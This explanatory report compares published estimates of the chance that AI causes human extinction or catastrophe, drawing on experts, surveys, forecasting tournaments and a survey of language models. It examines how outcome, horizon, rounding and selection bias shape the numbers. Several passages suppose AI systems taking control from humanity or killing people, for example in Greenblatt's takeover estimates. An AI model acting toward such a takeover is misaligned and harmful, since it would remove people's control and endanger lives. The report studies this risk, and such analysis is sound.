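| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 2023 | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI | 2100 |
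| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | None reported |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | 5–50% | Extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2023 | 2% | The generative AI race plays a central part in extinction | None |

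Only five of these fifteen estimates specify a calendar deadline. They also cover different outcomes. Krakovna was answering a question about her own death, which could come in a disaster that most people survive. Christiano's figure more than doubles when the outcome changes from most humans dying to an irreversibly damaged future. Both of his estimates also assume that someone has already built AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

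The condition attached to an estimate can matter even more. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave put the chance of serious harm at 60% to 70% if nobody worked on AI safety, 30% to 40% with a typical effort, and 10% to 20% with the best effort. An accurate quote that left out the condition could give a figure as low as 10% or as high as 70%.

### Near certainty

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. His odds therefore rose from about 1:4 to more than 4:1, roughly a sixteenfold increase or more. He didn't define the outcome for either figure.

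Yudkowsky's figure is harder to trace. Shendruk lists him at above 95%, as do Grey and Segerie, but neither list gives a date or quotation. AI Impacts puts his probability that artificial general intelligence will kill "literally everyone" at about 1, based on an essay he wrote in 2022. But when Hinton said in a video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident, a correction on the book's website described that as "an insane degree of confidence". "Above 95%" is a fair summary of Yudkowsky's position.

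The website also includes an objection to giving a single p(doom). One person may have a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think the world could but won't. For example, Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, gives a 60% chance of avoiding doom, which according to PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His 40% p(doom) would presumably be much higher if he thought a pause was impossible.

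Grey and Segerie put AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate at 99.9%, and Axios puts it at 99.99%. The chance of survival differs tenfold between the two figures, and neither has a deadline. Without a deadline, even a modest annual risk eventually becomes a near certainty. For example, a 1% annual risk compounds to 99.996% over a thousand years. Yampolskiy may mean something much more immediate, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone. The table above omits his estimate because it has no agreed value, definite outcome or time horizon.

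### Near zero

The person most often listed with the lowest estimate is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. Grey and Segerie give his estimate as below 0.01%. That figure probably comes from his remark, quoted in PauseAI's entry for him, that AI doom is "less likely than an asteroid". Converting the remark to a percentage requires assuming a probability for an asteroid strike.

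In a more recent post, quoted by Axios, LeCun said any guess would be a wild one and called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison allows a much higher probability, since someone who gave a nuclear holocaust a 5% chance could agree with him and still put AI doom at 0.5%. LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the risk, but these remarks are comparisons and don't include a probability.

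LeCun's reasons are more informative than his figure. dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) includes a transcript in which the journalist Nicholas Thompson tells Hinton that LeCun thinks current language models have no model of the world, learn mostly from text, can't plan, and are unlikely to turn against people unless someone designs them to. Hinton replied that AI was improving in all those respects. If LeCun's confidence depends on the limits of current systems, it could fall as the systems change, and an undated figure of 0.01% would not show that.

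Other sceptics also use comparisons instead of numbers. The software engineer Grady Booch likened the risk to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner and suffocating him. An exception is the engineer known as 15, founder of 15.ai, who wrote on X in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was below 1%, because people would keep finding ways to intervene. This estimate includes a number, an outcome and a deadline, while most of the famous estimates lack at least one of these.

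James Fodor also published a low estimate, in a 2020 critique of Ord's book, but two sources disagree about what it was. AI Impacts records it as 0.0005 in a column of fractions, which is 0.05%, while Hadshar's list gives 0.0005%. Either AI Impacts or Hadshar has probably confused a fraction with a percentage, so Fodor's estimate is either 200 or 20,000 times lower than Ord's 10%.

### Amodei, Bengio and Hinton

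In a 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That could happen in many ways that leave most people alive, so 25% is not his probability of extinction. Bengio's 20% is for a "catastrophic" outcome, which is similarly broad. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. The product of those two numbers is more than 25%, so his 20% may allow for attacks that fail, or he may have rounded.

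Hinton is the most useful case because he has given two different kinds of estimate. In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He said it was somewhere between 0% and 100%, laughed, and would add only that it was "not inconceivable". News articles repeated the phrase, often without the context given in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*.

In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put it at 10% to 20%. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book quotes only the "more than 50 percent" part of his answer.

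The first figure is what Hinton's own reasoning tells him, and the second is an all-things-considered estimate. The gap between them gives a rough idea of how much he defers to others. Suppose that the people he knows would say 5% on average, and that he takes a weighted average of their view and his own. To arrive at 15%, he would have to give his own view a weight of about 22%:

0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% ≈ 15%

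The 5% is invented, but any plausible value means that Hinton gives other people's opinions more weight than his own. Anyone who averages his 10% to 20% with sceptics' estimates therefore counts the sceptics twice.

Since then, Hinton has usually answered 10% to 20% to several different questions. In The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), it was the chance of extinction within 30 years. In a 2025 interview reported by Fortune, it was the chance that AI would take control away from people, and he called it a "wild guess". A few months later, Thompson suggested 20% within 20 years, and Hinton said "more or less, yes", then agreed that he meant a 20% chance of AI devouring everyone. A takeover must be at least as likely as a takeover that kills everyone, and the risk over 30 years must be at least as high as the risk over 20. Hinton's figures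 barely change with the question, which fits his own description of them as gut feelings.

### September and October 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts on X, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is over, but he didn't say how likely this was.

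Less than 90 minutes later, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views by the next day.

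Other researchers also gave their views, some with numbers and some without. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. Christiano had published separate percentages for several outcomes in 2023, but gave none this time.

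Later that month, in a video for the safety organisation Palisade Research, Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026), gives no deadline for this estimate, so it can't be treated as agreement with Hubinger's.

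Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, gave the highest of these numbers. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026) reports that he told a summit on 23 October there was a one in three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. He described this as an intuitive judgement. Five weeks earlier, in a Guardian essay, he had put the chance of an AI *takeover* at roughly one in three, without giving a time horizon in that passage. Either he thinks a takeover would come soon and almost always kill everyone, or he was using the same number for two different questions.

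Hubinger's and Turner's estimates cover only the period to 2036. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 1.1% for extinction by 2050, so Hubinger's estimate is at least nine times as high, even though its deadline is fourteen years earlier. Readers who mistake his estimate for an ordinary p(doom), which covers the century or all of the future, will underestimate how alarmed he is.

Some press accounts changed the deadline or removed it. The headline of Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline and attributes the result to Coxon, although the summary below it separates them correctly. Shendruk also moved Hubinger's figure to 2030. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in the article but "within the decade" above it, which many people would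 read as 2030. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) has no deadline.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans' Within 10 Years*, kept Hubinger's ten-year timeframe but changed "more than 10%" to "10%" and added the condition "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post contains no such condition, and his estimate already accounts for whatever safeguards people manage to build.

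### Why a list of names is not a sample

Grey and Segerie's list has twelve people, from Yampolskiy at 99.9% to the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. If you take the midpoint of each range, the median is 20% and the mean is about 38%. On ESPAI's general question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Going by the medians, the typical expert looks about four times as worried on the list as in the survey.

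One reason is that people with striking numbers get quoted. According to the newsletter Interconnects, some of the most extreme views of AI risk were the ones that reached the public in September 2026. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.3% has little reason to announce it, and a journalist has little reason to print it. Half of the 88 superforecasters in the XPT gave 0.38% or less for extinction by 2100, but they did so as members of a group, and hardly any lists of famous estimates include them.

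The choice of sources adds to this. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, takes its figures from a podcast search tool. The post describes Will MacAskill's 10% to 20% as among the lowest estimates in serious circles, although the median AI researcher's estimate is lower. The tool's maker, bardoonii, conceded that it covers AI safety podcasts, whose guests mostly take the danger seriously, and asked for episodes with people whose estimates are below 5%. The quotations page on the book's website is similarly selective, since everyone it quotes signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

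People also speak in round numbers. Nine people on that page give or accept a figure, and only Christiano's 46% isn't a multiple of five. No figure on the page is below 5%. Rounding barely changes a figure like 70%, but the smallest multiple of five above zero is 5%, so someone who believes 0.4% may say "basically zero" or compare the risk to that of an asteroid. A compiler then has to invent a figure or leave that person out.

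Compilers sometimes invent figures in the middle of the range too. Grey and Segerie list Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, at 50%. In 2022 he had written only that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming powerful AI would arrive very soon. The 50% seems to be the midpoint of the range he considered reasonable. The similar range attributed to Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, came from his interviewer, who proposed "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent". Leike said it was probably the range he would give too.

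Lists of estimates often keep old figures. Shendruk's undated table still gave Hendrycks's 2023 figure of 80% in September 2026, although Hendrycks's estimate had once quadrupled in two years. AI Impacts marks Aaronson's 2% as the most recent figure it knew of, but in October 2026 he gave 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom. AI Impacts warns that its entries are "glimpses" of people's thinking at one moment, and many people on its list had said that their numbers changed from day to day.

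### Whether AI company staff gain from high numbers

Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for marketing. The suspicion is reasonable, because saying that a company's product might end the world implies that the product is very powerful, which appeals to investors. Shendruk adds that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing and from who profits from it.

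The marketing explanation fits the details poorly. Hubinger wrote that his company, Anthropic, had no plan for controlling superintelligence, whereas a company using the danger to advertise itself would claim to know how to control the technology. Anthropic also stands to lose if people believe him. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, and Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

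Turner gave his estimate of one in three after leaving Google DeepMind, and it is more than three times the 10% that Nanda gave as a minimum while still working there. If money were pushing estimates up, people who leave the industry should give lower ones. Hinton has said he left Google to talk freely about the dangers. Former staff may have their own reasons to exaggerate, since dramatic warnings attract attention. But respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey had no audience to impress, and the median was 5% for both company and university respondents.

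Employees have also denied the charge. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% higher chance of survival. This is weak evidence, because he gave up nothing by writing it, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still feel that way once the flotation had made them rich. Coxon gave up his job, which is better evidence of sincerity. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in public to sound sensible. If so, the published numbers from inside the companies would be too low.

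Selection explains the high estimates better than financial interest does. Hubinger works on preventing an AI catastrophe, as Turner did at DeepMind, so both belong to a group selected for concern about the risk, like the summit attendees. Financial interest can also push estimates down. LeCun now runs his own AI company, AMI Labs, and a founder who wants to avoid heavy regulation has a reason to play the risk down.

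## All the estimates on one scale

The table lists the main figures from the previous sections in order of probability, each beside its question. Figures for groups are medians, and a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity.

| Estimate | Who, and when | Outcome | Horizon | Spread or stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | – |
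| 0.38% | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Highest answer about 100 billion times the lowest above zero |
| 1% | Good Judgment superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | – |
| 2.13% | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 2100 | – |
| 2–3.5% | Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, 2021–22 | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 0.00002% to above 77% |
| 3% | XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Mostly 0.1% to near certainty |
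| 5% | Carlsmith, 2021 (above 10% in 2022) | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | About 1% to 40% |
| 5% | ESPAI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | None | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| 5% | LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 10% | ESPAI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | None | 51% gave at least 10% |
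| 10% | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | About 3% to 30% |
| Above 10% | Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 2036 | – |
| 12% | XPT AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 2100 | – |
| 10–20% | Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | 2054 | – |
| 20% | Worried group in the adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or near-permanent collapse | 2100 | – |
| 25% | Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 5% to 95% |
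| 25% | Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | – |
| 33% | Turner, 2026 | AI kills humanity | 2036 | – |
| 46% | Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly damaged future | 10 years after powerful AI | 20% for most humans dying |
| 40–60% | Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, if companies proceed unimpeded | None | – |
| 70% | Kokotajlo, 2023 | "AI doom", undefined | None | – |
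| Above 77% | Soares, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | – |
| 80% | Critch, 2023 | Humanity does not survive | 2073 | – |
| Above 80% | Hendrycks, 2023 | Undefined | None | – |
| Above 95% | Yudkowsky, undated | Undefined | None | – |

### Where the values gather

Almost all the estimates of 1% or less come from superforecasters. Estimates from AI experts, AI researchers and Carlsmith are mostly between 2% and 5%. Those from safety specialists and many of the best-known public statements are between 10% and 35%.

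The estimates form three clusters and a thin tail. The tail runs fairly evenly from 46% to above 95%, so the estimates above 80% don't form a separate cluster. Apart from the Harvard audience's answer, each estimate in the tail is one person's opinion, whereas ESPAI's 5% is the median of 1,321 answers.

The gap between superforecasters and AI experts is less certain than their medians suggest. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals for the XPT's figures on extinction by 2100: 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for AI experts. The intervals overlap, and the sample of 29 AI experts is too small to determine their median to within a factor of ten. Better evidence for a real gap comes from the tournament's nuclear and biological specialists, whose median for extinction by AI was 2%, with an interval of 1% to 4%. ESPAI's much larger sample also gave estimates well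 above those of the superforecasters.

Some other forecasts fall between the clusters. Hadshar lists a forecast of 1.9% for extinction by 2100 from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some AI experts also fall outside the 2% to 5% range. The five who were best at predicting other participants' answers had a median of 0.24%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%, though five people is a very small sample.

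The gap between 5% and 10% probably exists because researchers favor round numbers, and hardly any chose a value in between. The estimates from 10% to 35% don't form a real cluster, because they cover the widest mixture of questions. The XPT's AI experts put catastrophe at 12%, which falls in this range, but extinction at 3%, which falls in the 2% to 5% range.

### How much depends on the outcome

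The adversarial collaboration gives the best measure of how the question affects the estimates, because the same two groups answered several versions of it. Hadshar and co-authors also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Worried group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
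| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Asking about the death of most people instead of extinction multiplied the sceptics' estimate by eight and the worried group's by only 1.6. Many sceptics doubted that anything could kill literally everyone, so their estimates depend more on whether the disaster has to do so. But wording can't explain the 32-fold gap that remained when both groups answered the same question with the same deadline.

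Many safety researchers think mainly about an AI takeover, which people could survive. To compare their estimates with estimates of extinction, you need the probability of extinction *given* a takeover. One safety researcher, commenting on the 2026 summit survey, put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that a takeover leads to human extinction at about 25%. Together these give

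0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

The 9% combines figures from two people, so it is neither person's own estimate, although the first researcher mostly agreed with Greenblatt's analysis. The chance of extinction within ten years must be lower than 9%, because Greenblatt allowed up to 300 years after the takeover for the last humans to die.

Greenblatt called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and thought it mattered little in practice whether the 25% should be 10% or 90%. But the difference is large in a table of extinction estimates, since the product is 3.5% at 10% and about 32% at 90%.

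Greenblatt also estimated that, on average, about half of the people now alive would die in a takeover. So someone who accepts these numbers could give a p(doom) of 35% for a takeover, about 18% for their own death in one, and 9% for extinction.

The same conversion gives a rough idea of what the summit attendees might have said about extinction alone. If only a quarter of their 25% was for futures in which humans die out, their figure would be about 6%, close to the 4.75% that the XPT's specialists in existential risk gave for extinction by AI. The summit figure would then be 16 times the XPT superforecasters' figure, instead of 66 times. The remaining difference would come from who answered, when they answered, and the summit's inclusion of other causes.

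The outcome being estimated matters even more for less extreme events. For 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts gave a smaller disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) a median estimate 31 times their median for a catastrophe.

### How much depends on the horizon

Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years. The simplest way to extend it to 2100 is to assume that every decade carries the same 10% risk. There are 7.4 decades from 2026 to 2100, and humanity has to survive all of them:

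1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%

By the same method, Turner's one in three becomes 95%, which would put him beside Yudkowsky.

Few of the people who give high ten-year estimates would accept this calculation. They usually worry about a particular event, the arrival of AI that people can't control. If such AI arrives in the 2030s and humanity comes through it safely, the danger should fall, because people will have learned to control such systems or stopped building them. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first decade and halves in each later one. The total risk by 2100 is about 19% instead of 54%.

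A constant rate is wrong in the other direction for someone who expects dangerous AI later, because the risk should be tiny now and grow. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP's median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it comes this century. A forecaster who accepts that date has little reason to expect as much danger in the 2020s as in the 2050s.

The tournament's answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 show how each group spread its risk over time. Subtracting each median from the next and dividing by the number of decades between them gives a rough average rate per decade. This treats a group's medians as one person's forecasts, so only large differences mean much.

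| Period | XPT superforecasters, extinction | XPT AI experts, extinction | LEAP experts, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2030 | 0.0001% per decade | 0.02% per decade | 0.7% per decade |
| 2031–2050 | 0.015% per decade | 0.5% per decade | 0.9% per decade |
| 2051–2100 | 0.07% per decade | 0.4% per decade | 0.6% per decade |

The superforecasters' rate rises by a factor of several hundred. The XPT experts' rate rises steeply and then levels off. The LEAP experts' rate hardly changes. Their combined forecast could look flat even if each of them expects one dangerous period, because they may disagree about when it will come.

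The two groups differed more clearly in a survey after the XPT, reported by Hadshar. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The AI experts gave 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200. At a constant rate, their 6% would have grown to about 13% by 2200, so they seem to expect most of the danger soon after the technology arrives. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, slightly more than a constant rate would produce.

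The two sides of the adversarial collaboration differed in the same way. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining what happens in the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

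The estimates between 10% and 35% spread out once they are converted to the same outcome and deadline. The summit's 25% falls to about 6% for extinction. Hubinger's figure is already for extinction, and it can only stay the same or rise when the deadline moves from 2036 to 2100. The differences between the original questions therefore make some groups look further apart than they are, and make Hubinger and Turner look too close to everyone else.

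### How the individual answers divide

The results of ESPAI's general question set limits on how many researchers fall into each of four bands. These limits depend on the assumption that the middle half of the answers, which spans 19 percentage points, runs from 1% to 20%, which is likely because people tend to give round numbers.

| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Share of AI researchers, 2023 |
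|---|---|
| Below 1% | 5–25% |
| 1% to under 10% | 28–48% |
| 10% to under 50% | 22–42% |
| 50% or more | 5–25% |

The true share in the top band is probably near the lower end. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows every answer to the five-outcome question in the 2022 survey. In that survey, 9% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance, 39% gave it a chance between 10% and 50%, and 52% gave it less than 10%. In 2016, only 3% gave it at least a 50% chance.

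AI researchers appear in every cluster and in the tail. AI Impacts warns against misreading a headline figure of 5% as meaning that one researcher in twenty expects disaster. By coincidence, the share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 50% chance was only slightly above 5% in 2022.

The XPT's answers were lower. Grilo's *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024) covers 163 of them on extinction from AI by 2100. At least 52% were estimates of 1% or less, including seven zeros, and fewer than 5% were estimates of 50% or more. The remaining 43% to 48% were in between.

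The range for AI was also unusually wide, with the 95th percentile 489,000 times the 5th. For extinction by nuclear war, the ratio was about 5,800. Difficulty with tiny probabilities can't fully explain the wider range for AI, because it would affect both questions.

### Percentages, ratios and odds

Which estimates look extreme depends on how you measure the distance between them. The table lists five estimates in ascending order and shows the distance from each to the next, measured in three ways. For Yudkowsky, it uses 95%, the bottom of his range.

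| Step | Percentage points | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad (0.00002%) to XPT superforecasters (0.38%) | 0.4 | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| XPT superforecasters to ESPAI researchers (5%) | 4.6 | 13 | 14 |
| ESPAI researchers to summit attendees (25%) | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Summit attendees to Yudkowsky (95%) | 70 | 3.8 | 57 |

Yudkowsky would be the outlier on a chart marked in percentages, with Thorstad, the superforecasters and the AI researchers all near the bottom. If each step multiplied the probability by ten instead, Yudkowsky would be close to the summit attendees and Thorstad would be the outlier. A scale where each step multiplies the odds by ten treats probabilities near 0% and near 100% alike. On that scale, Yudkowsky is further from the summit attendees than the researchers are from the superforecasters, but Thorstad is still the furthest from anyone else.

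None of these scales is right for every purpose. Percentage points are what matter for expected deaths, so a government deciding how much to spend on prevention should care more about the difference between 5% and 25% than about the difference between Thorstad and the superforecasters. Odds are better for judging how much evidence it would take to change someone's mind. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the risk is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't)

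To raise an estimate from 0.38% to 5%, a superforecaster would need evidence about 14 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one. A summit attendee would need evidence about four times as strong to reach 95%.

The same choice explains why the XPT's pooled answers have an arithmetic mean of about 9% but a geometric mean of about 0.4%. High answers dominate the arithmetic mean, which uses the percentage scale, while very low answers count for much more in the geometric mean because it uses the ratio scale.

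### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026 Kauk put ESPAI's general question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers.

Kauk averaged five answers from each model, while each researcher answered only once, so the comparison makes the models look slightly more alike than they are. The standard deviation of the models' averages was 4.6 percentage points. Kauk's figures for the variation between runs of the same model imply about 6 points for single answers, still far below the researchers' 23.

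The models' close agreement on a question that divides people is a reason for suspicion. They learned from text that includes the surveys and statements in the table above, where 10% recurs. It is Ord's estimate, the bottom of Hinton's range and the researchers' median for loss of control. Loss of control was also given as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers, so many of those answers may in effect be estimates of that risk alone.

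Kauk also thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by the training developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. Only 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, but a model can learn from a survey without mentioning it. Longer reasoning barely changed the average estimate, which fits repetition of a familiar figure better than a fresh calculation.

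More expensive models produced higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models costing $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) to 13.2% for those costing $16. Expensive models are usually more capable, so their higher estimates might reflect a better analysis of the danger, or just more of the safety literature, where estimates are high. If capability itself raised the estimates, newer models should also have produced higher ones, since the same price now buys a much better model. Kauk found that newer models' estimates agreed more closely but were not clearly higher.

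Even if the models were good forecasters, 241 of them would not provide 241 pieces of evidence, because they share training text, as the Forecasting Research Institute's four AI forecasters do. When *n* equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of *r* between each pair, they are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would be worth about two independent forecasters, and with 0.1 about ten. Both correlations are invented.

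Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Without that test, averaging the models' 10% with the human figures will mostly count the human figures twice.

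## How to correct an estimate for the chance that its argument is wrong

Carlsmith's 5% includes only a vague allowance for the chance that his whole argument is mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) shows how to make such an allowance explicit. The paper discusses particle colliders, which physicists had argued were extremely unlikely to cause a disaster, but its method works for any probability derived from an argument.

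### The formula

Suppose an expert calculates that some disaster, X, has a one in a billion chance of happening. Strictly speaking, that is the chance of X if the expert's argument, A, is sound. If A contains a serious mistake, the calculation is no longer a guide to the risk. The overall probability has to cover both cases:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". P(X|A) is the expert's *estimate*. P(not A) is the *failure rate*, the probability that the argument is wrong. P(X|not A) is the *fallback probability*, the probability you would give X if the argument were wrong. The formula is a basic rule of probability, so any disagreement about a corrected estimate is about the numbers that go into it.

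The argument is either sound or not, so P(A) is 1 minus the failure rate. That gives a simpler version:

corrected estimate = (1 − failure rate) × estimate + failure rate × fallback

= estimate + failure rate × (fallback − estimate)

The correction moves an estimate toward the fallback by the failure rate times the distance between them. With a failure rate of 10%, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, and no failure rate can move it past the fallback. An estimate that already equals the fallback stays where it is, however unreliable the argument.

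The table uses an invented failure rate of 1% and an invented fallback of 10%.

| Estimate | Corrected estimate | Change in percentage points | Corrected ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | +0.1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1.09% | +0.09 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 89.2% | −0.8 | 0.99 |

The 90% estimate moves furthest in percentage points, but the corrected figure of 89.2% is, for most purposes, the same. The smallest estimate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but that makes it a million times higher. At the other extreme, if an argument for doom left a one in a billion chance of survival, the same correction would raise that chance to about 0.9%.

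If an estimate is smaller than roughly the failure rate times the fallback (0.1% in this example), the possibility of a mistake contributes more to the corrected figure than the estimate does. If the fallback were also one in a billion, the correction would change nothing, however high the failure rate was.

The failure rate and the fallback must also refer to the same kind of failure. A report with a small arithmetic error may still reach a nearly correct conclusion. If the failure rate includes every such error, it should be high, and the fallback should be close to the original estimate. If it includes only errors that leave the conclusion without support, it should be lower, and the fallback should not depend on the argument. Combining the high failure rate with a fallback that doesn't depend on the argument makes the correction too large.

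### The safety of particle colliders

Colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that two of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. They worried that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They also worried that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state in which nothing could live.

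Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, many of them far more energetic, and that the Moon and the stars have survived them. A 1999 analysis used this reasoning to put the risk from strangelets at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ (one in 500 million) for each year that RHIC ran.

*Probing the Improbable* points out that this analysis needed around 30 steps. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be:

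1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

A 0.3% chance that the argument is wrong is more than a million times the calculated risk of one in 500 million, so the calculated figure describes only a small part of the uncertainty. This doesn't mean that RHIC had a 0.3% chance of destroying the Earth, because a mistaken argument can still have a true conclusion.

The safety case for RHIC did have a gap. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, the only people left to discuss it would be on planets that survived. After correcting for this effect, they still put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. The experts had missed a real flaw, which is evidence for a substantial failure rate. But because the risk was still tiny after the correction, the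 case is also evidence for a low fallback.

The main safety analysis of black holes at the LHC, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. It is hard to see how an argument could justify that as an overall probability. Even if the argument had only a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, the probability of disaster if it were wrong would have to be below 10⁻²⁸.

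### How often scientific arguments fail

To estimate the failure rate, Ord and colleagues started from how often journals retract scientific papers. They treated this as a minimum, since many papers with serious mistakes stay in print. They concluded that for many arguments the failure rate is above one in a thousand.

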